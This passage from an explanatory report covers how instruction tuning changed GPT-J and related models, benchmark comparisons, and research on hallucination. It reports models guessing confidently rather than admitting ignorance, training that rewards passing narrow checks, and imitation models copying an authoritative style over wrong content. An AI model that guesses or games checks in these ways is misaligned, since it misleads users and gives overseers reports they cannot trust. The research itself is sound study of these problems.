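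Adding pretraining text helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the version tuned without pretraining text (γ = 0) scored 13.1, and the version tuned with it scored 15.2. On these tests, tuning added little knowledge or skill and sometimes took some away, though it made the models much more pleasant to use.

### An independent comparison

OpenAI ran the preference experiment on its own products. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) independently tested 30 models from 12 organisations for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). Before this, developers had tested the average model on only 18% of HELM's 16 core tasks, often under different conditions. HELM gave every model the same tasks and prompts, usually with five worked examples. The models included GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, davinci and text-davinci-002, the tuned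 model OpenAI was then selling.

Liang and colleagues calculated how often each model was more accurate than another model on the same task. Text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of these comparisons. A 530-billion-parameter base model from Microsoft and NVIDIA came second, and a tuned 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic came third. Davinci was among the ten models that won clearly more than half of their comparisons. All of the ten whose developers had disclosed their size had at least 50 billion parameters. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are smaller, were not among the ten.

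GPT-J did much better at predicting text. It and GPT-NeoX-20B were among the five best models at this on the Pile, which they had trained on, and on two other collections, one of tweets and one of English from around the world. Text-davinci-002 was not among the five. Pretraining teaches models to predict text, but among models from different developers, skill at this was a poor guide to accuracy on the tasks.

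Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning brings broad advantages, because two of the three most accurate models had it. The Anthropic model is better evidence. It nearly matched a base model ten times its size on most tasks, which suggests that tuning made up for its smaller size. However, it fell well behind on tasks that depend on remembering facts. For example, it answered 28.7% of a set of real search questions without a reference text, while the larger model answered 38.5%.

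Text-davinci-002 is weaker evidence, because it also had newer pretraining than davinci. Its base model, code-davinci-002, solved 52.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, while text-davinci-002 solved 35.0% and no other model solved more than 16%. Text-davinci-002's lead over those other models must therefore have come from pretraining. HELM also provides little evidence about RLHF in OpenAI's models, because text-davinci-002 had only supervised fine-tuning. Some people had assumed it was trained with RLHF, as the LessWrong discussion of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* shows.

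HELM found a gap between open-weight and proprietary models on every core task, but on most tasks the best open-weight model came within 5 points of the best proprietary one. The larger gaps were mainly on tests of knowledge and on ranking search results. The strongest open-weight model overall was Meta's OPT with 175 billion parameters, so these small gaps do not apply to GPT-J. None of the open-weight models had much training on human preferences, and the researchers thought such training might narrow the gap further.

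The five worked examples probably made base models look better than they would have to an ordinary user, because examples make the task clear. Someone who typed a bare request into GPT-J gave it no examples. The layout of the question also affected results. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the software evaluated each ending separately, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when the endings appeared together as in an exam.

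Such comparisons soon left out EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) covered GPT-4 and newer open-weight models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, but neither EleutherAI model. Developers now often release open-weight models with instruction tuning. A later Stanford CRFM leaderboard for Arabic, for instance, includes the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters.

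### What is known about ChatGPT's training

OpenAI has described ChatGPT's training only in outline. According to its launch post, OpenAI used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. It started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could use a model's suggestions. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. To train the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

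The post does not give the number of trainers or conversations, or the values of β and γ. It also has no preference results to compare with the 85% and 73% figures for InstructGPT.

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimisation, which the drift penalty is meant to limit. ChatGPT also tended to guess what a user meant by an ambiguous question when it would have been better to ask.

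## What happened when GPT-J was trained to follow instructions

EleutherAI warns on GPT-J's model card that the model will not respond to a prompt the way ChatGPT does, because it has had no instruction tuning. Anyone could download GPT-J and try to add this training, and three companies, Together, Databricks and Nomic AI, did so within about five months. All three started from the same 6-billion-parameter base model, so their results show what tuning can change when pretraining stays the same.

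| | GPT-JT | Dolly 1.0 | GPT4All-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Together | Databricks | Nomic AI |
| Release | November 2022 | March 2023 | Spring 2023 |
| Training data | 3.53 billion tokens, much of it ordinary text | About 52,000 requests with answers | About 800,000 requests with answers |
| Source of the answers | Public collections of tasks | text-davinci-003 | Mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Hardware | Several machines with slow network links | One machine with eight A100 chips | One machine with eight A100 chips |
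| Training time | Not published | 30 minutes | About 8 hours |
| Developer's evaluation | Classification and other HELM tasks | Sample answers, standard tests | Perplexity, standard tests |

### GPT-JT

Together released GPT-JT the day before ChatGPT came out, and described its training in *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022). The first 2.62 billion tokens used UL2, a training objective from Google in which the model fills in missing stretches of text as well as continuing it. The other 0.92 billion tokens were 55% text from the Pile, 20% from each of two public task collections, Natural-Instructions and P3, and 5% worked solutions with each step of the reasoning written out. The total was less than 1% of the 402 billion tokens used to pretrain GPT-J.

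Together also wanted to show that such training does not need a data centre's fast network. With the usual method, each machine would have exchanged 633 terabytes with the others, which would take about 1,440 hours over one-gigabit-per-second links. The company skipped most of these exchanges and cut the total to 12.7 terabytes.

GPT-JT was good at sorting text into categories. On RAFT, a set of realistic classification tasks, Together reported that it beat most other models, including some with over 100 billion parameters, and came close to text-davinci-002. But its tuning data included Natural-Instructions and P3, which contain many tasks of this kind. Together also compared GPT-JT with GPT-J on HELM's core tasks, and marked all but five of the tasks in its chart as overlapping with the tuning data. Classification was a small part of what OpenAI's customers wanted, so it is hard to tell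 from these results whether GPT-JT could write an advertisement or plan a trip on request.

### Dolly 1.0

Databricks took its data from *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford. The Stanford group started with 175 requests and answers written by people and used them as examples in prompts to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained using data written by paid contractors. The model generated 52,000 new requests and answers for less than $500 in API fees.

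Taori and colleagues used the data to tune LLaMA 7B, one of the base models Meta had released to researchers in February 2023, and called the result Alpaca. Five of the students who built Alpaca compared it blind with text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89 times.

Databricks then trained GPT-J, which was nearly two years old, on the same data to produce the first version of Dolly. Training took half an hour and used each example once. Data Storage ASEAN's *Databricks Launches Dolly 2.0, the World's First Truly Open Instruction-Tuned LLM*, a company press release, puts the cost below $30. *Dolly Replication* reports repeating the training in six hours on a workstation with two graphics cards.

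Conover, Hayes and colleagues at Databricks published answers from GPT-J and Dolly side by side in *Hello Dolly* (2023). When asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J produced what looks like the transcript of a panel discussion, in which one speaker advises against writing love letters to the dead, while Dolly wrote a letter. When asked for five science fiction books to read next, GPT-J wrote about its habit of procrastinating, while Dolly gave a numbered list of five.

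Dolly's answers were less impressive in content than in form. Its list has *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice and includes *The Lord of the Rings*, which is fantasy. Its love letter to Poe says that "the moment I saw you, I never wanted to see you again". Databricks picked these examples and reported no blind ratings of Dolly against GPT-J, but the difference is plain enough that ratings are hardly needed to establish it. The programmer Simon Willison, in his own post, *Hello Dolly* (2023), agreed that tuning had turned a model that was "extremely difficult to interact with" into something much more like ChatGPT.

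### GPT4All-J

Nomic first tuned LLaMA 7B on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. According to *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023), Nomic collected about a million answers in a week in March 2023, then discarded refusals, malformed text and very short replies, leaving 437,605 examples. Many people wanted a model for commercial use, which LLaMA's research licence did not allow, so Nomic repeated the work with GPT-J.

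Nomic added creative writing and multi-turn conversations to the training data for the new model. The earlier model had tended to discuss how it would write a poem instead of writing one. In *GPT4All-J*, their report on the new model, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues say that training the final version cost $200 and all their experiments cost about $5,000. They also spent about $800 on OpenAI's API for the two projects.

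Their evaluation of its answers was limited. They measured the model's perplexity on reference answers to requests from an existing dataset. Models tuned on Nomic's data had much lower perplexity than a version of Alpaca. Low perplexity shows that a model assigns high probability to answers of that sort, but not that its own answers are right or that people would like them.

### Test scores before and after tuning

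Nomic AI's *Model Card for GPT4All-J* gives the percentage of correct answers on seven tests for GPT-J, two models tuned from it, and text-davinci-003. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science facts and how they apply.

| Test | GPT-J | GPT4All-J v1.0 | Dolly 1.0 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
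| BoolQ | 65.4 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 88.1 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 83.8 |
| HellaSwag | 66.2 | 63.4 | 67.6 | 83.4 |
| WinoGrande | 64.1 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| ARC, easy | 62.2 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 83.9 |
| ARC, hard | 36.6 | 36.0 | 38.7 | 63.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 38.2 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 51.0 |
| Average | 58.4 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 75.7 |

Dolly closed about a tenth of the gap in average score between GPT-J and text-davinci-003, and GPT4All-J closed none of it. Nomic released three more versions of GPT4All-J with cleaner or larger datasets, and their averages ranged from 57.8 to 58.6. GPT4All-J's scores on individual tests did change, rising 8 points on BoolQ and falling more than 7 on the easy science questions. OpenAI had also seen some scores rise and others fall when it tuned GPT-3.

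Because text-davinci-003 also had newer pretraining, the remaining gap of 15 points or more can't be attributed to OpenAI's tuning alone.

Databricks' *dolly-v1-6b Model Card* also describes Dolly as "only marginally better" than GPT-J on these tests and slightly worse on WinoGrande. The company's later *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* gives the geometric mean of the seven scores, which is 0.566 for GPT-J, 0.583 for Dolly 1.0 and 0.602 for GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's larger base model, without any instruction tuning. Moving to the larger base model therefore raised the score about twice as much as instruction-tuning GPT-J.

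Databricks concluded that existing benchmarks had "meaningful limitations", since scores barely changed even though anyone who tried the model could see a difference. The benchmarks do have this limitation, but that doesn't mean they failed. The software only compares the probabilities of the answer options, so a model that rambles in reply to a request can still score well. The tests measure knowledge and simple reasoning, and scores most likely stayed flat because tuning left both roughly unchanged.

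One result on the 57-subject knowledge test seems to contradict this. Together's model card for an early version of GPT-JT lists 49.3% with five worked examples, while EleutherAI had measured 27.6% for GPT-J without examples. Less than 1% more training is unlikely to have taught the model that much about law and medicine. But GPT-JT had been trained on many tasks with set answers, so the exam format was probably more familiar to it. Some of those tasks may also have resembled the test. The same early version scored 1.2% on a set of school mathematics problems.

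### Was it the instruction data?

Based on their work on Dolly, Conover and colleagues suggested that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT might come from instruction data "rather than larger or better-tuned base models". If so, companies that couldn't match OpenAI's pretraining could still catch up cheaply.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this idea with more data and several base models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of it came from about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the site ShareGPT. The rest came from a public research dataset and from chat servers where people talked to ChatGPT bots.

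About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This surprised the researchers, who also tested the models on knowledge and coding. Tuning on the broad set of conversations left accuracy unchanged or lowered it on every test. More data did not improve accuracy, but a larger base model did.

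They also tried a narrower kind of imitation. For this they had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test built from real search queries. These are the percentages of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly:

| Base model | Before tuning | After tuning on broad conversations | After tuning on short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
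| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT got 31%. The narrow data closed more than half of the larger model's gap, while the broad data widened it.

Crowd workers missed the weakness because the tuned models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily tuned model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, on a second attempt, 83%. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose with tuning from 57% to 98%. In one example, a tuned model explained the difference between two machine learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the substance completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

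The models also learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did, so they produced less toxic text as the amount of imitation data grew. Nomic AI saw the same effect and considered it unwanted, so it removed mentions of being an "AI language model" from the data for one version of GPT4All-J and apologies for not answering from the data for the next.

Some of this evidence is open to challenge:

- The researchers scored Natural Questions by exact match, so a correct answer inside a chatty sentence could count as wrong. The fall from 20% to 15% may therefore be partly a change of manner, and they themselves blame a conflict between conversational data and the format of the tests.
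- The 6,000 short answers can have covered only a small fraction of the facts in the test. The rise to 27% probably came largely from practice at giving short answers, which suggests that the base model knew more than its first score indicated.
- ChatGPT's own training data may have included some of the test questions, which would make the gap look larger than it was.
- All the tuning was supervised. Gudibande and colleagues note that one could also use the stronger model to rank answers for RLHF, or choose the prompts more cleverly, and that either might work better.

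These points weaken the claim that broad imitation damages a model's knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence that it adds knowledge. The results with GPT-J suggest the same. When Nomic replaced GPT-J with LLaMA 13B for its next model, the average on the seven tests rose from about 58 to 65.3. Untuned LLaMA 13B scored 63.0, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from the new base model.

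By August 2023, the best open-weight model in a longer version of that table averaged 70.0, which Anand and colleagues describe as over 92% of text-davinci-003's average. That percentage overstates how close the two models were, because random guessing would score about 36. If only the points above random guessing are counted, the open-weight model scored 86% of text-davinci-003's total.

Databricks had reported "qualitative gains", and it was largely right about the way GPT-J answered. Gudibande and colleagues agree that imitation improves style and instruction following, and that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy the behaviour of another group's model. Half an hour of training taught GPT-J to write a letter on request, but it could not replace the much larger pretraining run behind OpenAI's models. The training may even have done some harm, because a model that learns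 to copy answers containing facts it doesn't know may learn to guess, as Gudibande and colleagues point out.

### OpenAI's terms and the data Databricks' staff wrote

Alpaca, Dolly 1.0 and GPT4All-J shared a legal problem. OpenAI's terms of service, as quoted in *Dolly Replication*, did not allow customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because of these terms, LLaMA's licence and the lack of adequate safety measures. Databricks chose a base model that businesses could use freely, but had to restrict Dolly 1.0 to research too because it was trained on Alpaca's data.

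Nomic released GPT4All-J's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its report noted that the answers in the training data came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose terms prohibited developing models that compete commercially with OpenAI. Nomic's licence could not release a company from terms that company had accepted from OpenAI. It was less clear whether those terms bound someone who had downloaded the model but never used OpenAI's API, and a cautious business would have wanted to settle that question before building a product on the model.

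For Dolly 2.0, released in April 2023, Databricks asked its 5,000 employees to write the training data instead of using any OpenAI output (Tech Brew, *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). They wrote about 15,000 requests with answers, in categories from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions about a passage. This is slightly more than the 12,725 prompts OpenAI had used for supervised fine-tuning. Databricks published the data under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use, so other developers could tune their own models on it.

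Dolly 2.0 dropped GPT-J, and its largest version used Pythia, a newer EleutherAI base model with 12 billion parameters. It therefore differs from Dolly 1.0 in both tuning data and pretraining. Despite having twice the parameters, it had a lower mean score on the seven tests, 0.568 against 0.583. Databricks attributed this to the make-up and size of the tuning data but said the question needed more study. Untuned Pythia 12B scored 0.560, slightly below GPT-J, and this must account for part of the difference. Databricks also said that the new model could not write well-formatted letters, which the original could. The benefit of Dolly 2.0 was mostly legal, since a business could now use an instruction-tuned model and its data without having to interpret OpenAI's terms.

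### Tests of instruction following that software can check

Neither crowd workers nor multiple-choice tests reliably measured how well these models followed instructions. Developers now often choose instructions so that a program can check whether a model followed them. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) traces this approach to IFEval, a 2023 test, and explains that human and model judges were expensive and their results hard to reproduce.

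IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). A prompt might call for a product description of under 100 words that contains no commas and uses the word "waterproof" twice. A program counts the words, commas and uses of "waterproof", but does not check the quality of the description. An answer that meets two of the three conditions gets two out of three in the score for individual instructions and zero in the score for whole prompts.

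*CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to programming. Its test has 1,200 tasks in Python, Java, C++ and Go, with an average of 13 constraints each, such as naming a variable in a certain way or avoiding a certain kind of loop. GPT-4 judged whether each answer met each constraint, and its judgments correlated with those of human experts at 0.87. Scoring did not involve running the programs, so the score measures how well the code follows the instructions, not whether it works.

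The table gives four measures as percentages. The third counts a constraint as met only if the answer also meets every constraint it depends on. The fourth is the longest unbroken run of constraints met, as a share of the list.

| Model and tasks | All constraints met | Average share met | Share met, with dependencies | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 9.2 | 43.5 | 38.4 | 30.6 |
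| GPT-3.5-turbo, Python | 9.2 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all languages | 7.8 | 41.5 | 35.7 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, all languages | 10.2 | 41.0 | 36.2 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all languages | 41.4 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all languages | 44.4 | 72.7 | 69.2 | 65.2 |

Qwen2.5-3B is an open-weight model with half as many parameters as GPT-J. On Python, it beat GPT-3.5-turbo, the API counterpart of the original ChatGPT, on three measures and tied on the fourth. Across all four languages, GPT-3.5-turbo was slightly ahead on three of the four measures. By late 2024, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop followed coding instructions about as well as the model GPT4All-J was trained to imitate. Qwen2.5-3B had newer pretraining than GPT-J, so better tuning alone does not explain the result.

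In tests by Yan and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 came first on three of the four measures, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often met every constraint in a task. They nevertheless write that, among the top-ranked models, proprietary ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed open-weight ones, and suggest RLHF as one reason. All the models had trouble with prohibitions, and often used "if" statements when told not to.

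Software checks are also useful for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces OpenAI's reward model and rewards the model being trained when its answer passes. This needs neither human rankings nor another company's outputs, but it can teach a model to satisfy only the particular checks it trained on. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench to test for this problem, with 58 types of constraint that models were unlikely to have practised. Most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and did poorly on new ones. Researchers were still using both IFEval and IFBench in 2026, when *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* reported results on them.

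Newer work also suggests that the "small, high quality dataset" Databricks praised has limits. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared models tuned on selected subsets of a dataset with models tuned on all of it. The subsets produced better results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset produced better results on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. A few thousand good examples may be enough to make a model answer like an assistant, but following precise instructions seems to require training on many more kinds of request.

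## False statements and invented software packages

An answer can meet every condition in a prompt and still be false. Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term also covers references to things that do not exist, such as a software package nobody has published.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

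Pretraining encourages false statements. In ordinary text, a date usually follows "was born on", and "I don't know" almost never does. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that came next, so a model that moved half its probability from dates to "I don't know" would add 0.69 to its loss every time a date came next. Training therefore favours a date even for a person who wasn't in the training data. The model can spread its probability over many dates, but the software still picks one, and the resulting sentence looks the same as one about a well-known birthday.

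Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, turned this intuition into a theorem. They compared writing true statements with a task that should be easier, which is sorting statements into true and false. If a model is bad at the sorting, it must also produce falsehoods:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model generates a false statement.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false.
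- err_iiv is the model's error rate at sorting ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the test statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. A statement counts as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above this threshold and the share of the training text that does.

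In the proof, twice the sorting error equals the fraction of false statements above the threshold plus the fraction of true text below it. Each false statement above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so if a tenth of all false statements are above it, the model generates them at least a tenth of the time. A well-calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. True statements there have a probability of 1/|E| or less each, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest must go to false statements.

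A birthday question with a fixed answer format has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers (|V|/|E|) is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misjudges whether a birthday statement is valid 15% of the time, it will state a false birthday at least 29% of the time.

Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised some of the dates it saw once, but the 20% figure is used to estimate how many people it never saw. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample belong to people who appear only once, the next birthday has roughly a one-in-five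 chance of belonging to someone new.

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, and real text has many, so actual error rates should be higher. Hallucination can still be avoided. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be bad at predicting text, which is what models are pretrained to do.

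Some mistakes have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, although the spelling is in the question. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

### Why tests reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both get the same 45 right and the same 5 wrong. On the other 50, Model A says it doesn't know, while Model B guesses and gets 5 right.

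| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, no answer | 45, 5, 50 | 50, 50, 0 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 45% | 50% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 5% | 50% |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 9% | 100% |
| Score with one point off for each wrong answer | 40 | 0 |

Model B is more accurate, but Model A does better on every other measure. Any of the three middle rows could reasonably be called a hallucination rate, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

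Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still put an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score:

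*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. In the example, Model B's extra guesses are right 10% of the time, so even a penalty of one-ninth of a point would erase its lead.

The evidence for this part of their argument is weaker. The survey shows that benchmarks reward guessing, and developers plausibly train models to do well on them. But the survey did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it cannot show how much changing the rules would reduce hallucination.

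Guessing affects both open-weight and proprietary models. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without letting them search the web. The proprietary GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a different title and year, and all were wrong. One question is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that none of the three reliably avoided guessing when it lacked the answer.

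### Popular misconceptions

Some falsehoods are common in the training data. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. When asked what happens if you draw a pentagram, GPT-J answered, "You will be possessed by the devil."

TruthfulQA tested GPT-J, several sizes of GPT-3, and GPT-Neo, a series of smaller EleutherAI models also trained on the Pile. People judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counted as true but uninformative. The last column subtracts the third column from the second, leaving the answers most likely to mislead someone.

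| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | Informative but false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-J | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-3 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
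| GPT-3 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

The largest model in each family was the least truthful. Lin and colleagues' main explanation is that a larger model is better at predicting human text, including the misconceptions in it. For example, when they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the 6.7-billion-parameter model answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

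Some other feature of the questions might instead have caused the larger models' errors, especially since the researchers tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 questions after this filtering and wrote the other 380 without it. Several checks count against this explanation. GPT-J and GPT-Neo showed a similar trend, although the researchers had not used them to filter the questions. Rewording the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

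But the smallest models were truthful largely because they gave fewer informative answers. At every size, between 19% and 28% of informative answers were true, with no steady decline as size increased. GPT-J and the largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative equally often, 18.2% of the time, despite the difference in size. Uninformative answers can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid answering.

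The prompt also had a large effect. When it encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers 58.1% of the time instead of 20.4%. Most of the gain came from declining to answer, so the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, compared with 87% for a person with internet access.

### Rare facts

Size helps more with questions about facts than with questions about myths. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on how often its training data mentions a fact. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They could do this for GPT-J because EleutherAI had published the Pile. For GPT-3, they had to estimate the counts from a public dataset.

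For every model tested, including GPT-J and its relatives, accuracy rose with the number of documents that supported the answer. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that supported selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents and changed little on those that had lost few. People who could see the relevant text also did best on the rarest facts, so those questions were not unusually hard. The document counts were rough, since only about 60% of a sample of matched documents contained relevant information, but the retraining result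 makes it likely that repetition itself helps a model learn a fact.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a subject is. They wrote templates for 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and generated about 14,000 questions. GPT-NeoX-20B answered 25% correctly and GPT-3 35%. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, the models were much closer:

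| Model | Correct on the 4,000 least popular questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15–16% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 16% |
| text-davinci-003 | 19% |

Text-davinci-003 also had newer pretraining and instruction tuning, so size may explain less than these three or four points. But the EleutherAI models were given 15 worked examples, while OpenAI's were given none to save money, which may have narrowed the gap. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, because a model can often infer someone's country from their name.

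Mallen and colleagues found that larger models were little better at recalling rare facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of parameters. They define "rare" differently, which may explain the disagreement. It matters little in practice, because Kandpal and colleagues calculated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents. More varied training data may not help much either, since the Pile and other large datasets mostly cover the same facts poorly.

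In tests by Mallen and colleagues, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters and a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in its prompt beat text-davinci-003 without one on the 4,000 least popular questions. But retrieval also turned text-davinci-003's right answer into a wrong one on 10% of all questions, usually because the search had found the wrong paragraph.

Neither study separated wrong answers from refusals. But most of GPT-J's misses were probably false statements, because the examples in the prompts were questions followed by answers, and a base model tends to continue the pattern.

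### What instruction tuning changed

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which had the same pretraining but further tuning. On requests where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, contractors found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's.

These figures measure whether an answer sticks to the supplied text, not whether it is true. Summaries, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up only about 9% of customers' prompts. The figures also combine models of different sizes, so they do not show whether tuning helped small models as much as large ones.

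On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. Results were similar on the questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered against GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to do so, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood with confidence.

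Tuning does not always have this effect. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was 25% lower on average after RLHF, and that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop. This does not directly conflict with the InstructGPT result, because the multiple-choice test requires a model to rank the true option above a popular myth, whereas InstructGPT wrote its own answers and could be noncommittal. OpenAI had also told its contractors to consider truthfulness, and other preference data may not reward it.

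John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT, has explained how supervised fine-tuning could make hallucination worse. Example answers that contain facts the model never learned train it to make up facts, while examples that decline questions it could have answered train it to withhold information. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which facts the model has learned. The Decoder reported that Schulman expected the same problem in small models tuned on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca, Dolly 1.0 and GPT4All-J were. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that supports part of this argument, in which tuning on new information first reduced hallucination and then increased it.

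Pretraining mostly determined how many facts a model could recall, while tuning changed how it used them and especially how it responded when it had no answer. This fits OpenAI's view that tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. A well-tuned GPT-J might have answered "I don't know" more often, but it would still have lacked most rare facts.

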